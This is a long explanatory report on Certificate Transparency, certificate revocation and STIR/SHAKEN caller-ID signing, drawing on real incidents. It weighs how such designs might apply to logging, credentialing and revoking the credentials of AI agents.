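Google Chrome began requiring logging for extended validation certificates, a category with stricter identity checks, on 1 January 2015. It extended the requirement to all certificate types in April 2018, according to Certera, a certificate vendor. Certificates from a CA that refused to take part would have triggered warnings in the world's most popular browser. Safari and Firefox now have the same requirement.

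PGP relied on its users to vouch for keys, and most never did. CT required nothing of users or most website owners, because the CAs did the logging. A few browser makers could impose it on a limited number of CAs, which needed their approval to stay in business. No one had similar power over PGP's users or keyservers.

The closed list of CAs also protects the logs from the flooding that wrecked PGP's keyservers. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* notes that its production logs accept certificates only from trusted CAs, so an attacker cannot fill them with output from 50,000 throwaway keys. Domain owners have no say over entries. Google, for example, cannot keep a false certificate for google.com out of a log, and would not want to, because logging makes the certificate visible.

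The drawback is that browser makers decide which CAs and logs count, and which software users benefit. DeBlasio (2026) notes in *Change to Chrome's CT policy* that Chrome enforces CT only for CAs on its default list, which leaves out the private CAs that many companies run for their own networks. Until Chrome changed its rules in 2026, even listed CAs could issue unlogged certificates if they accepted that browsers would reject them. DigiCert, a large CA, told its customers that from June it would log everything, including test certificates.

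### Symantec's test certificates

The early rule for extended validation certificates helped expose an unauthorized precertificate within nine months. In mid-September 2015, Google learned that Thawte, a CA belonging to Symantec, had issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had never requested. SecurityWeek reported that it appeared in the CT logs. Symantec replied that its quality-assurance staff had only been testing, and that an audit had found 23 such certificates, covering five organizations.

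Google's staff found several more such certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec then audited itself again and announced that it had found another 164, covering 76 domains. Loeb (2015) also reports 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec had been issuing such certificates since 2009, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

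Symantec's own audits found most of the roughly 2,600 certificates. The logs covered only part of what CAs issued at the time, but a handful of log entries showed that the first audit was incomplete, which was enough to force a second one. With the logs, an outsider could check a company's account of its own conduct without the company's help, which Google could not have done with DigiNotar in 2011.

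Google then used its control of Chrome to put pressure on Symantec. It demanded an outside security audit, and in December 2015 it stopped recognizing one of Symantec's root certificates, the top-level certificates on which all the others depend. After further findings, it announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop trusting all of Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert the same year. The logs provided the evidence, but a website owner with the same evidence and no browser would have had much less leverage.

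### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Someone with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 who could also intercept a user's traffic might learn which sites the user visits or send the user to the wrong ones.

Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve such certificates without Cloudflare's permission, the first on 18 February 2024 and the last on 26 August 2025. They named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and Fina explained that it had been testing its systems and that someone had entered the wrong address. All twelve were in the public logs. It took more than eighteen months for anyone to raise the alarm:

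| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | Fina issues eleven more, and revokes four of them within minutes |
| 1 September 2025 | Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on a programmers' forum |
| 2 September | A report reaches Cloudflare's vulnerability program, where staff misjudge it |
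| 3 September, early morning | Staff misjudge a second report |
| 3 September, later | Cloudflare's team sees a report on a public mailing list and declares an incident |
| 4 September | Fina revokes the last three certificates still in force |

Zhang (2025) reported the certificates to Mozilla's mailing list on 3 September in *Incident Report*, although anyone could have done so a year earlier. Zhang listed them and noted that Fina's customers were very unlikely to have shown that they controlled the address.

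Cloudflare was about as well placed to notice as any company could be, since it operates CT logs and sells a service that alerts customers to certificates issued for their domains. It lists three failures of its own. Its alert system did not handle certificates for IP addresses. It had so many names and certificates that staff could not keep up with manual reviews, and it had not built good enough filters. It had also left alerts switched off for some of its domains because they were so noisy. The last two problems would affect any large organization that has to find rare bad entries among many good ones.

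Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices did not, so no browser rule forced Fina to log its test certificates. Most programs that look up internet addresses do not check for timestamps, so an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against them just as well, and Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky.

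A case from October 2026 shows how much depends on that check. A researcher reported that eight signing keys of the CA eMudhra were each only a single byte long. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in under a second. Anyone who had tried this since April 2025 could have signed certificates for any website. But no website certificate from these CAs had ever appeared in a log, and Chrome rejects unlogged certificates by default, so the missing entries were good evidence that Chrome had not accepted a forgery. DigiNotar's investigators could draw no such conclusion from missing entries. Many programs outside browsers that download software, move files or run servers do not check logs by default, so a forgery used against them would have left no public trace.

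### One log, two histories

The proofs so far work only if everybody sees the same tree head. A dishonest operator, or a thief with the log's key, could create a split view by keeping two trees, showing the victim one that contains a false certificate and monitors one that does not. Each tree has a properly signed head and passes both proofs, so the split stays hidden until someone compares the heads. Browsers require timestamps from two logs, which makes the attack harder because the attacker needs two bad operators.

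Two people who hold conflicting tree heads can expose the operator, because no consistency proof can connect the two heads. The designers expected browsers, websites and monitors to share the tree heads they had seen, which is called gossip. The IETF described comparing roots as an efficient way to detect such conflicts, and its engineers drafted a gossip protocol, but it never became a standard. One difficulty is privacy, because a browser that reports which certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user has visited.

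Witnesses avoid this problem. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last tree head it saw from a log, requests a consistency proof for the next one and countersigns only if the proof holds. A browser that accepts only countersigned tree heads can verify that the witnesses have seen the same history, without revealing anything about its user. An attacker would then have to corrupt enough witnesses as well as the log operator.

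Browsers do not require witnesses for today's certificates. The nearest thing in use is a test program for Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format that Chrome is developing to prepare for quantum computers. Quantum-resistant signatures are large, so the CA signs a single tree head that may cover millions of certificates, and a website sends the browser an inclusion proof instead of the usual chain of signatures. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) points out that, with this format, a CA cannot issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree.

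But the CA now runs the log of its own certificates, which makes a split view more tempting. Chrome therefore wants other organizations to copy each log and countersign it. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires each participant in the trial to run such a mirror for the others to use. CAs would in effect watch their competitors, which helps, though they also share an interest in keeping the rules light. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) expects the new certificates to be in production by roughly the end of 2027.

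### What it takes to run the logs

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates, now issues more of them in a day than existed worldwide in 2013. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, describes how this volume strained the original design. Six months of entries took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and running the logs cost nearly a million dollars a year. Monitors that tried to read every entry overloaded the machines. When the operators limited their speed, the monitors fell behind, which defeats the purpose of a log. Several important logs also missed the 24-hour deadline for adding entries, and browsers can stop trusting a log for that.

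Few organizations have been willing to run a log, which Aas attributes to the cost. Operators also gain little, because the benefits go to domain owners and users, who pay nothing for them.

In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed a cheaper log design. It keeps the Merkle tree but stores it as plain files, called tiles, of 256 hashes or certificates each. A finished tile never changes, so an operator can put it in ordinary cloud storage and let others keep copies, without running a database to handle each request. The log adds an entry before it returns the timestamp, which removes the long wait between the promise to include a certificate and its inclusion. Chrome began accepting these logs in March 2025, at first only alongside a timestamp from a log of the older design, according to Chrome Security's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025). Let's Encrypt set 28 February 2026 as the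 shutdown date for its old logs and now runs only tiled ones.

The new logs seem to cope well. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, describes an incident at one of them after submissions had jumped from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log rejected most submissions for half an hour, but it lost none of the ones it had accepted and added them all within its 60-second limit.

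Monitors have to keep up with such changes too. MerkleMap, a log-search service, says in *Static Certificate Transparency* that it will not read tiled logs. A monitor that skips these logs misses any certificates recorded only in them. MerkleMap also disputes Let's Encrypt's cost figures and puts a reasonable database bill at no more than $200,000 a year. Suvorov (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, found that most tiled logs run one of two programs, so a serious bug in either could affect many operators at once.

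### Who can tell that an entry is false?

In September 2026 attackers took over the registries for web addresses in Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. A CA usually checks that an applicant controls a domain by asking for a small change to its address records. The attackers could make that change for any domain under .gh, .sl or .as, so they obtained valid certificates for domains including google.sl and youtube.as. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no fault with the CAs, which had followed their procedures.

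The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026), a news report, traced twelve false certificates for Google and YouTube through the logs. Only comparison with other certificates exposed them. Every other recent certificate for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own CA, while these came from Let's Encrypt and ZeroSSL. The CAs revoked them between 34 hours and six and a half days after they first appeared in a log. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* repeats a count of 32 across all the victims. Google used the logs to find some of the others but warned that it might have missed some. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*, it advised owners to watch all their domains, including unused ones.

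Google would like future CAs to publish their proofs of domain control as well, so that outsiders can repeat the check. Those proofs would expose a CA that skipped the check, as Fina did, but on their own they would not have caught these attackers. The address records did contain what the CAs asked for, and only the domain's owner knew for certain that nobody had ordered the certificates.

The cryptography would carry over to agents easily, since a Merkle tree can hold any kind of record. If B logged its complaint about the 4,000 malformed requests, B could not quietly delete or reword it later, and A could not have it removed. Limiting who may write to the log, like the closed list of CAs, would keep out floods of junk, but it would also shut out the individuals and small services that a permissionless system is meant to admit.

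Enforcement would carry over only in part. A browser checks the certificate before it connects and can refuse the connection. C could likewise turn away any agent that arrives without a logged authorization from its operator, and if a few large platforms did this, operators would probably comply as quickly as the CAs did. But the authorization shows only what A permitted, not what the agent then did. B could ask for a log entry about the malformed requests only after its servers had received them.

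The domain owner is the hardest part of Certificate Transparency to replace in a log of agent conduct. Google knows every certificate it has ordered, wants to find the ones it didn't, and can search for them by name. A is in that position only when somebody else signs records in the name of A's agent, for instance with a stolen key. If B's complaint is true, A may know it and has good reason to deny it. If A logs a false, flattering account of its agent's dealings with B, B could recognize it as false but gains little from reading A's records. A customer of A would recognize a purchase they never asked for, but wouldn't know that the agent had also been pestering B.

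Records of what agents did are harder to publish than certificates because they may contain private information, such as a patient's prescription or a firm's purchasing plans. A certificate contains little beyond a website's name, which its owner wants the public to know. The parties could keep the private information out of the log by publishing only a hash of each record, but a monitor could not tell from the hashes which records concerned it.

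## Revoking web certificates: why withdrawal is harder than issuance

A false certificate still works after someone finds it in a public log, because a certificate is a signed file whose signature passes every test until the expiry date, whatever the CA has learned since. The CA issues a certificate by sending the file to one customer, but to withdraw it, the CA has to notify every browser that might receive a copy. An attacker only has to block that notice from reaching the victim's browser.

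### Lists, live checks and missing answers

The oldest tool is the certificate revocation list (CRL), in which a CA publishes the serial numbers of the unexpired certificates it has withdrawn. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an overview from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, examines a list that Let's Encrypt issued on 22 April 2026. The list held 1,562 serial numbers and scheduled its next update for 1 May, so a program that had downloaded it could miss new revocations for nine days. Some lists were also far too long to download while a page loads. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found lists of up to 76 megabytes.

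With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser queries the CA about a single serial number and receives a signed response. This was faster than downloading a revocation list, but in 2012 the median check still took about 300 milliseconds, and it revealed to the CA which site the user was about to visit. The response could also be out of date, because CAs prepare responses in advance. APNIC reproduces one that was valid for a week.

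Browsers often received no response to their OCSP requests. Many hotel networks, for example, block everything except their own login page until the guest has logged in, and that page may itself need a certificate. If browsers had required a response (hard-fail), they would have locked the guest out, and anyone who took a CA's OCSP servers offline would have taken down every site that used its certificates. Browsers therefore accepted the certificate when they received no response (soft-fail). ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Google's Adam Langley, compares these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can impersonate a website to somebody can usually block that person's OCSP requests as well.

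In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the CA's signed answer and sends it with the certificate. This removes the delay and the privacy problem, but an attacker with a stolen key can leave the answer out. To prevent that, the certificate needs a marker requiring browsers to reject it if the answer is missing. Liu and colleagues found that only 3 percent of certificates were on servers with stapling.

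Google gave up on live checks in Chrome and began sending browsers a short list of revoked certificates through the update system. An attacker has to block a victim's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one request. But in 2015 Liu and colleagues found that the list contained only 0.35 percent of all revocations. Langley had hoped that CAs would mark the important revocations so that Google could leave out the routine ones, but two years later he reported in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) that they mostly hadn't.

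### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption software that ran on a large share of web servers. Anyone could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, including its private key, and the theft left no trace on the server. Every affected site needed to fix its software, get a new certificate for a new key and have the old certificate revoked.

In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked how the million most popular sites responded to Heartbleed. They identified 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen. Three weeks later, the owners had replaced only 27 percent of them, and more than 87 percent were still unrevoked.

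Even sites that replaced their certificates because of Heartbleed left 60 percent of the old ones unrevoked, so a thief who had the key could have gone on using them. A fifth of those unrevoked certificates had two years or more left before they expired. In 4 percent of the replacements, the owner reused the old key in the new certificate, which gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

The CAs' systems did not cause the delays, since 95 percent of the revocation lists were less than a day old. Revocations dropped every weekend, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people caused the delays, although they could not tell whether these people worked for the sites or the CAs. According to Liu and colleagues, site administrators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocations, and browser makers saw little point in checking because administrators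 rarely revoked. No mobile browser that Liu and colleagues tested checked for revocations.

*Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites a Cloudflare estimate that the mass revocation after Heartbleed added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bandwidth bill, because the CA had to distribute longer revocation lists.

### Fitting every revocation into a browser

Researchers proposed CRLite in 2017, and Mozilla later rebuilt it for Firefox. It gives each browser its own copy of all known revocations, so the browser can check a certificate instantly without revealing to anyone which one it looked up. The obstacle was the size of the full set of revocation lists, which Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts at 300 megabytes. The system compresses this to about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day.

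Mozilla's CRLite depends on the public logs of Certificate Transparency. In November 2024 the web had over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones. CRLite starts with a compact filter that flags every revoked certificate but also flags some valid ones by mistake. For these totals, Schanck's formula sets the error rate at one in 64, or about 14 million false alarms. Normally nobody could list a filter's false alarms in advance, but Mozilla can find them by running every logged certificate through the filter. It then adds a table with roughly one bit per flagged certificate to distinguish the revoked ones from the valid ones. Mozilla saves more space by treating each certificate authority separately, because some revoke far more than others. The result took up 6.7 megabytes and covered 93 percent of the certificates that users of Firefox's test version encountered.

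Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop Firefox users in 2025 and updates it every 12 hours. Chrome's revocation list still held only about 1 percent of revocations, or about 35,000 out of four million. Mozilla argues that nobody can safely pick out the important revocations, because about half give no reason and some owners may prefer not to disclose a theft.

### Letting certificates expire

Langley had argued for years that certificates should last only a few days, so that a CA could withdraw one by not renewing it. This requires automatic renewal, which few sites had when certificates cost money and lasted for years.

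In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules, voted to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The limit falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days a year later and 47 days on 15 March 2029 (Encryption Consulting, *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029*). Of the 30 CAs that took part in the vote, 25 were in favor (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). TWCA, which abstained, called the last step "too drastic" and feared that sites unable to automate would give up encryption (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

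On 6 August 2025 Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service, which had been answering about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt kept no record of who asked about which site, but a government could have forced it to keep one.

Let's Encrypt also offers optional certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, which it updated in July 2026, notes that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. APNIC doubts that cutting lifetimes from 90 days to 45 achieves much, because attackers now need only minutes. That seems right for attackers who act immediately, but some owners left their certificates in place for years after Heartbleed, and a 47-day limit would have made those certificates expire within weeks.

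### The customers who would not let go

In July 2024 DigiCert, the CA that had bought Symantec's certificate business, discovered that it had been checking some domains incorrectly. It asked applicants to publish a random code in their address records, but had left out the underscore required before it. The mistake almost certainly didn't help any impostor get a certificate, but industry rules still required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. SecurityWeek (2024) reported that this covered 83,267 certificates belonging to about 6,800 customers.

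DigiCert sent its warnings late on 29 July. Some customers mistook the email for phishing, and most had no automatic way to replace a certificate. Alegeus, a healthcare company, went to court the next morning. About three and a half hours before the deadline, it obtained an order forbidding DigiCert to revoke Alegeus's certificates. Operators of critical infrastructure were also asking for more time. Within an hour of the order, DigiCert extended the deadline to five days. It meant to limit the extension to exceptional cases, but so many customers claimed to qualify that staff could not review the claims and gave everyone until 3 August. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report, names the lack of automation as the main cause.

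The CA/Browser Forum slides *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarize the arguments. Alegeus said that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits, whereas DigiCert would lose nothing by waiting. The slides' counterarguments are that customers accept immediate revocation in their contracts and that somebody needs to explain its public benefit to courts. The people who rely on certificates were not a party to the case. They seldom are, because an outage immediately hurts one identifiable company, while prompt revocation slightly reduces a risk for millions of people.

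Browser makers can act on behalf of those strangers, and a month earlier Google had announced that Chrome would drop another CA, Entrust, partly for revoking certificates too slowly. In DigiCert's case, Google replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions, but that the delay alone would not lead to punishment. One commenter on the incident report concluded that DigiCert should have revoked first and told its customers afterward.

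An issuer of agent credentials would face the same pressure. A pays for its agent's credentials, and B, which wants them withdrawn, does not.

### Signatures that outlive their keys

A browser needs to know whether a certificate is good now, but somebody investigating A's agent months later needs to know whether the signer's certificate was good at the time of signing. By then, the certificate may have expired. Revocation lists are poorly suited to this because CAs drop certificates from them after expiry. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) notes that most revocation statuses disappear soon after the certificate expires. If B's key was stolen in May and its certificate expired in June, an investigator in December might find no trace of the theft.

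Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, handles this with very short certificates and a logged time:

1. The developer's computer generates a new key pair for this one signature.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's CA issues a certificate that ties the key to that account for ten minutes.
3. The computer signs the program and gets a signed timestamp from an outside service. The signature also goes into a public log.
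4. The computer deletes the private key.
5. Years later, anyone can check that the timestamp falls within those ten minutes.

The certificate's expiry no longer matters, and little remains to steal or revoke. The person checking still has to trust the timestamp, and someone has to preserve the old public keys of the CA, the log and the timestamping service. The developer's account is now the weak point, since a thief who takes it over can request certificates in the developer's name. But Sigstore logs the certificates it issues, so developers can look for any they did not request.

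### Stolen on Tuesday, discovered on Friday

Suppose B signs its complaints with a key that is valid for a year. A thief copies the key at noon on Tuesday, and B notices the theft and revokes the key at noon on Friday. The thief can backdate a false complaint, so C has to rely on the outside timestamp.

| Date in the record | Outside timestamp | Does it still count? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | Yes, it existed before the theft |
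| Monday | none | No, unless somebody can show a copy from before the theft |
| Monday | Thursday | Not on the signature alone, since the thief may have backdated it |
| Wednesday | Wednesday | Not on the signature alone, since B or the thief may have signed it |
| Saturday | Saturday | No, B had already revoked the key |

B can keep genuine records from the doubtful days usable by checking them against its server logs and signing them again with a new key. A receipt from the other party to the transaction would be better evidence, because B's new signature shows only what B claims on Friday.

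The revocation has to apply from Tuesday, and the standard format for revocation lists has an optional field for such a date. But B may not know the date. Heartbleed left no traces and had been in OpenSSL since March 2012, so a cautious investigator would have had to distrust two years of signatures from an affected server.

A signer can also lie about when its key was stolen. If A's agent signed something embarrassing on Wednesday, A could claim on Friday that a thief had taken the key on Tuesday. C could demand evidence, or hold A responsible for everything signed with the key before A reported the theft. The second rule would be harsh on honest victims, but it would give operators a strong reason to protect their keys and report thefts quickly.

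### Three kinds of withdrawal for agents

If A's agent signs one record a minute, it signs 4,320 records between noon on Tuesday and noon on Friday, and a thief with its key can add any number of false ones. A six-day credential covers up to 8,640 of the agent's actions, and without outside timestamps all of them could be in doubt. A ten-minute credential would reduce that number to ten and give the thief at most ten minutes, though software can do a lot of damage in that time.

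Credentials this short-lived put a heavy load on the issuer. Each agent needs 144 a day, so a million agents would need 144 million, compared with the tens of millions of certificates that CAs now issue daily for the whole web. If the issuer goes offline for an hour, every agent stops working, which is the hard-fail problem again. And if the thief has stolen what the agent uses to renew its credentials, the thief can keep renewing them until Friday, and all three days are in doubt again. A could at least find the extra credentials if the issuer logged them.

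Withdrawing authority differs from revoking a stolen key. When a company halves its purchasing agent's spending limit, as in the example from Reid and colleagues, the agent's earlier records remain sound. The change must not apply retroactively, or the company could escape Tuesday's purchase by withdrawing the authority on Friday. If credentials expire after ten minutes, the old limit remains usable for ten minutes at most, provided the seller checks the credential when the deal closes and not only when talks begin. For a large purchase, the seller should probably ask for live confirmation and refuse the deal if none arrives. This hard-fail policy is much easier to accept for one $20,000 order than for every page on the web.

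B's complaint about the 4,000 malformed requests calls for another kind of withdrawal. B wants other platforms to trust A less, and the complaint should still apply when A changes keys. Short key lifetimes make this harder, because a complaint that names only a ten-minute key stops affecting A once the key expires. The complaint has to name something that A can't easily replace, such as a registered company, and whoever issues A's next credential has to link it to the same name. Web certificates are no model for this, because CAs check who controls a domain and not how its owner has behaved. The closest parallel is Chrome's treatment of Entrust, which worked because there are few CAs and Google knows them all.

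### Correcting a false complaint

B may also have accused the wrong agent. A CA that revokes a certificate by mistake never takes the entry off its list. APNIC explains that the site gets a new certificate with a new serial number instead. This does the site little harm, since nobody holds the old revocation against it. The equivalent for a wrongly accused operator would be a new identity without a past, which a guilty operator would also want.

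If B's complaint about A is in a log whose entries cannot be deleted, B can add a signed withdrawal that refers to the complaint by its hash. C then has to find both entries, and anyone who wants to harm A can pass on the complaint by itself. Revoking a false certificate poses the same problem. Complaints could be made to expire unless B renews them, so that B could withdraw one by doing nothing, but true complaints would also lapse if B lost interest or went out of business. Alternatively, the log could hold only hashes while B stores the texts elsewhere. B could then delete the text of a false accusation, though the log would still show that an entry had existed.

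B might refuse to admit the mistake. A could log a reply, and an arbitrator they had both accepted in advance could log a ruling, but C would have to decide how much weight to give each. A could also sue B, as Alegeus sued DigiCert, or pay B to withdraw a true complaint. A withdrawal should therefore include B's reasons and evidence, so C can judge whether B really made a mistake.

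## Signed caller ID: telephone companies vouching for their customers

Caller ID used to show whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. This let a business show its main number on every outgoing call, but scammers used it to pose as banks and government agencies, a practice called spoofing. After Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, telephone companies in the United States had until 30 June 2021 to begin signing the caller ID of calls on their internet-based networks. They use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which Canada has also adopted.

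A telephone company signs a new statement for every call, about the customer making it, whereas a web certificate ties a key to a website for weeks or months. The people who rely on the signed statement have never dealt with the company or the customer. Agent attestation would work in much the same way. Signed caller ID is a federation run by the industry, and its governing body, STI-GA (2026), counted more than 1,900 participating companies in 2025.

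### How a company signs a call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, wants to tighten the system. Its proposed rules, FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), also explain how it works today:

1. A telephone company files a revenue form with the FCC, gets a company number and registers in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the list of companies whose calls others may accept.
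2. An administrator chosen by the governing body checks these three things and gives the company a token that proves it may take part.
3. The company shows the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities and receives a certificate. The certificate expires, so the company has to come back with a valid token.
4. When a customer makes a call, the company signs a short message containing its own name, the caller's number and an attestation level. The message travels with the call, along with the address of the company's public key.
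5. The receiving company checks the signature and gives the result to analytics software, which helps decide whether to block the call, label it as spam or let it through.

The attestation levels are A, B and C (no relation to firm A and platforms B and C):

| Level | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A, full | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
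| B, partial | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C, gateway | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

A swindler who rents a real number can qualify for even level A, and many now do. In *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* (2025), Bercu told Congress that criminals cycle through thousands of genuine numbers and use each only once or twice. The technical standard also lets each company decide what counts as a customer's right to a number, on the theory that careless companies will get a bad reputation.

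### Signatures lost on older networks

The signature travels in the message that sets up an internet call. Older telephone networks use signaling that has no room for it, so if one company on the route has such a network, the signature is lost there and every later company receives an unsigned call.

TNS, which sells call analytics, reports that 85 percent of calls between seven of the largest carriers were signed in 2025, but only 17.5 percent of calls between smaller carriers (TNS, 2026). It put the figure for the large carriers at 86 percent in 2024 (TNS, 2025).

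TransNexus, which sells signing and robocall-blocking software, counts the calls that reach its customers, several hundred telephone companies. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that a record 54.8 percent of calls arrived signed, five years after the deadline. Calls signed at level A made up 33.8 percent of all calls, up from 28.2 percent the previous November. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, the company says it suspects that some signers deliberately send calls through older networks to remove their own signatures.

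Nearly half of all calls lack a signature, so a receiving company can't treat a missing one as a sign of fraud. The FCC has proposed barring companies from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks, but the rule wouldn't cover older networks.

### How many robocalls carry a signature?

A robocall plays a recorded or artificial voice, which is legal if the recipient has agreed to it. TransNexus's figures for August 2026 show that robocalls were less common at the higher levels:

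| Attestation level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Of all calls, 3.2 percent were robocalls, so level A does give the receiving company some information. But level A is by far the most common level, so it still accounted for about 39 percent of the signed robocalls in the table. If the 3.2 percent includes unsigned calls, about 43 percent of all robocalls arrived with one of the three levels. These are rough estimates, because the three shares add up to 47.5 percent, not the 54.8 percent that TransNexus gives for all signed calls.

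Studies of illegal calls show worse results. The FCC quotes a 2025 estimate from Numeracle, which sells identity services to business callers, that 48 percent of illegal calls had level A. Some of those signatures were presumably correct, because a swindler may have the right to use the number displayed. The American Bankers Association, whose members are frequent victims, studied only spoofed calls. It found level A or B on more than half of 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers.

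The clearest evidence of false signing comes from calls that display invalid numbers, which no customer can have the right to use. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave level A to about 8 percent of these calls, while other carriers gave it to 57 percent.

### Lingo Telecom and the imitation of President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, potential voters received 9,581 calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who knew nothing about the calls. Steve Kramer organized them, and Life Corporation passed them to Lingo Telecom in Texas. Lingo signed 3,978 of them at level A and sent them on to voters.

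The FCC's settlement, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), describes how Lingo chose that level. Lingo allowed some customers to display numbers that other telephone companies had assigned. It gave these calls level A if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their numbers. Life Corporation, a Lingo customer for 16 years, had signed this certification, and Lingo had researched the company in the past. Lingo made no further checks on whether Life Corporation's customers were allowed to use the number.

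Lingo was thus vouching for someone it had never dealt with, relying on a promise from a company that paid it. Receiving companies couldn't tell this from the signature, which showed an ordinary level A. According to FCC (2024), this made them less likely to notice that the calls might be spoofed.

The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million in May 2024 and settled in August for $1 million and a compliance plan. The settlement payment was about $251 for each call Lingo signed. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September and referred the fine to the Justice Department in December, as it does with unpaid fines. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) shows that the government collected no fines in 2024 under the main law on robocalls and spoofing.

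### What the regulator did about false signatures

The FCC already required telephone companies to know their customers and take effective measures against illegal calls, but left the details to them. In spring 2026 it proposed specific checks. For example, before accepting calls from another telephone company, a company would have to collect the other company's earlier business names, a real street address and the names of everyone who owns at least 10 percent of it. Another proposal would prevent a repeat of the Lingo case by letting a company give level A only if it had assigned the number itself or the customer presented a certificate from the company that had. These were still proposals as of May 2026. That September, 49 states were still urging the FCC to make telephone companies vet their partners, according to NewsRadio 1360 KKTX's *Oregon Joins 48 States Urging FCC For Robocall Protections*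 (2026).

The FCC has already limited signing by third parties. Some telephone companies had let a contractor sign their calls with the contractor's certificate, so the signature named the contractor instead of the telephone company. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), which took effect that September, still lets a contractor run the software but requires the telephone company to choose the attestation level and use its own certificate. More than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, most of them from June through September.

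The FCC's strongest measure is to remove a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database, because other companies must then refuse its calls. This resembles browser makers' power over certification authorities, but the database had 10,872 entries in April 2026, too many for anyone to know them all. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries. STI-GA found only 52 possible matches among its signers, of which seven had lost their tokens by the end of 2025. Some of the companies had quickly registered again, and others had a second entry under the name of an owner or affiliate.

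The FCC has continued to use this power. In October 2026 it told carriers to block Digital Solutions, which had not dealt with suspected illegal robocalls or corrected its certification (Keith, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*, 2026). In November it cut off eight more companies for ignoring requests to help trace calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026).

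Exclusion works poorly against people who can start another company. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that send illegal calls until somebody detects them, then reappear under a new name. Investigators came across 30 or more new telephone companies a month in 2025, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, which summarizes their findings. The investigators also found that a few companies had signed calls with revoked certificates.

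### Who pays the signer?

The caller pays the telephone company that signs the call. Numeracle told the FCC that these companies are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Callers want level A because a lower level makes blocking more likely. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, fears that telephone companies will give its users' calls level C and that others will then block them. A telephone company that checks every number may lose customers to one that doesn't. False signatures harm the people who answer the calls, and those people have no say in who signs.

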